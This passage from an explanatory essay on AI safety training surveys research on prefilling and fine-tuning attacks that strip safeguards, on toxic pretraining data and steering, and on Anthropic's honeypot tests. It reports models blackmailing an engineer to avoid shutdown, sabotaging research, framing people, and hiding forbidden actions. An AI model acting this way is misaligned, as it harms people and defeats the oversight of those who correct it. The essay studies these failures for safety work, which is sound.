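| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained about as useful on ordinary requests, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. Some of the improvement may come from extra safety training of any kind, since the table compares the retrained model only with the original. The protection was strongest against the attack that most resembled the new examples.

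Other methods let the model abandon a bad start or discourage it from continuing. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes an earlier method that lets a model produce a special reset token, which discards the reply so far and starts again. Preference training already shows a model complete bad replies, marked as worse than an alternative, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranged this training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed unsafe replies about 2.7 times as strongly as the ordinary version, and the resulting models resisted prefilling better.

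The model may already contain the information it needs to recover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones every 25 tokens. The probes worked better as replies got longer, but the signal was clear only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So the model seems to encode that a reply has become harmful without reliably acting on it, much as ReCogDrive seemed to detect obstacles but did not brake for them.

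### Leaving toxic text in pretraining

If recovery examples help because they include some bad conduct in fine-tuning, removing all bad conduct from pretraining might be a mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suspected that a model trained on few examples of toxicity would store it in a direction that overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, as the street-map model did with its intersections.

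They measured the overlap, or *entanglement*, of feature i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where each v is a direction of length one in the model's activations. If E_i is 0.8, pushing the activations ten units along one direction also moves them eight units along another. In a toy transformer with 12 features and only four dimensions, some overlap was unavoidable. A feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more than the others, and its entanglement fell towards their average as its share of the data grew.

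For a more realistic test, the researchers trained language models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between zero and 25% of the data. Probes on the model trained with the most toxic text were better at recognising toxicity, but on average by only about one percentage point. A few parts of the network became especially accurate, which was the more useful change.

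They then *steered* the models by shifting activations in 30 of those parts away from toxicity as the models generated text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two tests, and the loss on ordinary text. A higher loss means that steering has damaged the model's general ability.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
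| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Training on toxic text made the model better when it was steered, though worse when it was not. With weak steering, the benefit is clear on both tests. The last two rows compare models that lost about the same amount of general ability. In that comparison, the model trained on toxic text does better on one test and slightly worse on the other.

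The benefit also depended on the method. Including 10% toxic text lowered the Toxigen score from 38.9 to 27.5 with preference training, but only from 39.3 to 37.6 with supervised fine-tuning. When toxic text exceeded 10% of the data, steering became less effective again.

This is decent evidence that examples of bad conduct can make such conduct easier to control, but the evidence has a confound. Li and colleagues added the toxic text to a fixed clean dataset, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion. Without a model given the same amount of extra harmless forum text, it's unclear how much of the effect came from toxicity and how much from more varied, informal language. The forum posts are also exploratory data only by analogy, because they show the model what abuse looks like but not what happens when an assistant is abusive to a user.

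### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes the case for filtering pretraining data. It removed text about biological threats to protect models that anyone can download and retrain. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to restore the knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore it either, though that fine-tuning weakened safeguards added after pretraining.

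Safety behaviour added at the end of training can be much easier to remove. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six steps. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer. In another experiment with harmful examples, penalising changes to the first five tokens kept the final rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. These attacks restored the model's willingness to answer, while those in *Deep Ignorance* tried to restore missing knowledge, so the numbers of steps aren't directly comparable.

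The two findings on pretraining data are compatible because they concern different kinds of content. An assistant has to recognise insults to avoid writing them or to respond well when a user does, so narrow coverage of insults is a defect. It can refuse a request for weapon-making instructions without knowing how to make the weapon, so narrow coverage there is intended. Neither finding settles what to do with text that might help a model both recognise harm and cause it, such as detailed accounts of fraud.

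### Training on values

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its assistant, Claude, and other companies' models sometimes behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model about to be shut down might blackmail an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace Claude's behavior largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. Good conduct in chat had not carried over to situations where the model could act by itself.

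Their main tests were three *honeypots*, which are scenarios that offer the model a tempting way to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the bait:

| Added training data | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
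| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because in every example the assistant refused a temptation much like those in the tests. To produce the third dataset, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions when it wrote its replies, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. Both the second and third datasets showed the right action, but the third more often explained why it was right. The results were similar when the researchers matched the number of examples across datasets.

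An explanation can also describe actions that were not taken. After the advice training, one sample reply listed blackmail as an option and gave reasons for rejecting it. This resembles the self-reflection method for language agents, but there, explanations without observed outcomes made performance worse. The results may differ because an agent in an online shop needs facts that only the shop can supply, while pretraining has already taught a model what blackmail does to people. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this possibility.

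In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. This dataset was far less like the tests but worked as well as a set 28 times its size. However, Claude had also rewritten its replies, in an extra step, to fit the *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. So the advice format alone did little, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the replies.

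### A good test score and a poor audit

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct than the honeypots. Training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots lowered misconduct on the honeypots but not on separate measures in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of the versions compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training close to a test can be risky because it removes the visible symptom and makes the wider problem harder for developers to detect. Tests of Pomerleau's van in the same direction it was trained on had a similar weakness.

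Training on documents can also change a model's behaviour without demonstrating that behaviour in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of which targeted the honeypots. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

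These documents may work by changing what the model expects an AI to do. In one honeypot, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name. The researchers suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, the name would act somewhat like the "novice" and "expert" labels in the grid-world experiment.

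In their simplest test of diversity, they kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and made the developer's instructions more varied. Honeypot scores then improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. As with the renamed moves in Sokoban, variety in an apparently irrelevant part of the input helped.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show more directly that demonstrations of good conduct can leave values undetermined. They trained models on documents discussing different descriptions of intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on the same examples. Two models could still end up with different values, because the examples fitted both sets of values, just as the steering expert's recordings fitted several environments. The earlier documents affected which set a model adopted.

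Researchers still disagree, even within Anthropic, about how well such training generalises. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted in December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. This broad judgement about many training efforts makes it less likely that the methods of Kutasov and colleagues have solved the general problem, though it doesn't refute the particular gains they measured.

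Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark left out of the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents optimised for several safety benchmarks at once, a broader target than a single set of honeypots. These failures also had public benchmarks already, so the result is weaker evidence about misconduct that nobody has thought to measure.

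### When a small set of good examples is enough

The best-known case for small curated datasets is *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies. Human evaluators rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of response to use.

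Qi and colleagues' experiments with models that had no safety training support part of this view. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, and Google's Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers made the replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Both models had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues. Anthropic extends the idea to character in its *persona selection model*, arguing that assistants appear to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to instil this behaviour.

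The prefilling attacks show the limit of that argument. A small change to the opening can produce a whole pattern of good conduct, but a different opening can produce a bad one, though the model may know enough to reply well in both cases. Training on a thousand excellent replies can therefore be enough for ordinary conversations and still leave the model unreliable when a conversation starts badly.

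Adding examples of bad conduct to the training data can also teach a model to behave badly. Li and colleagues' models wrote more toxic text as the share of forum posts rose from zero to 20%, and the extra examples became useful only after later treatment. The 100 harmful examples that undid Llama-2's safety training contained much the same kind of text as the recovery examples, but the loss rewarded the model for producing the harmful answer, whereas with the recovery examples it rewarded the model only for stopping.
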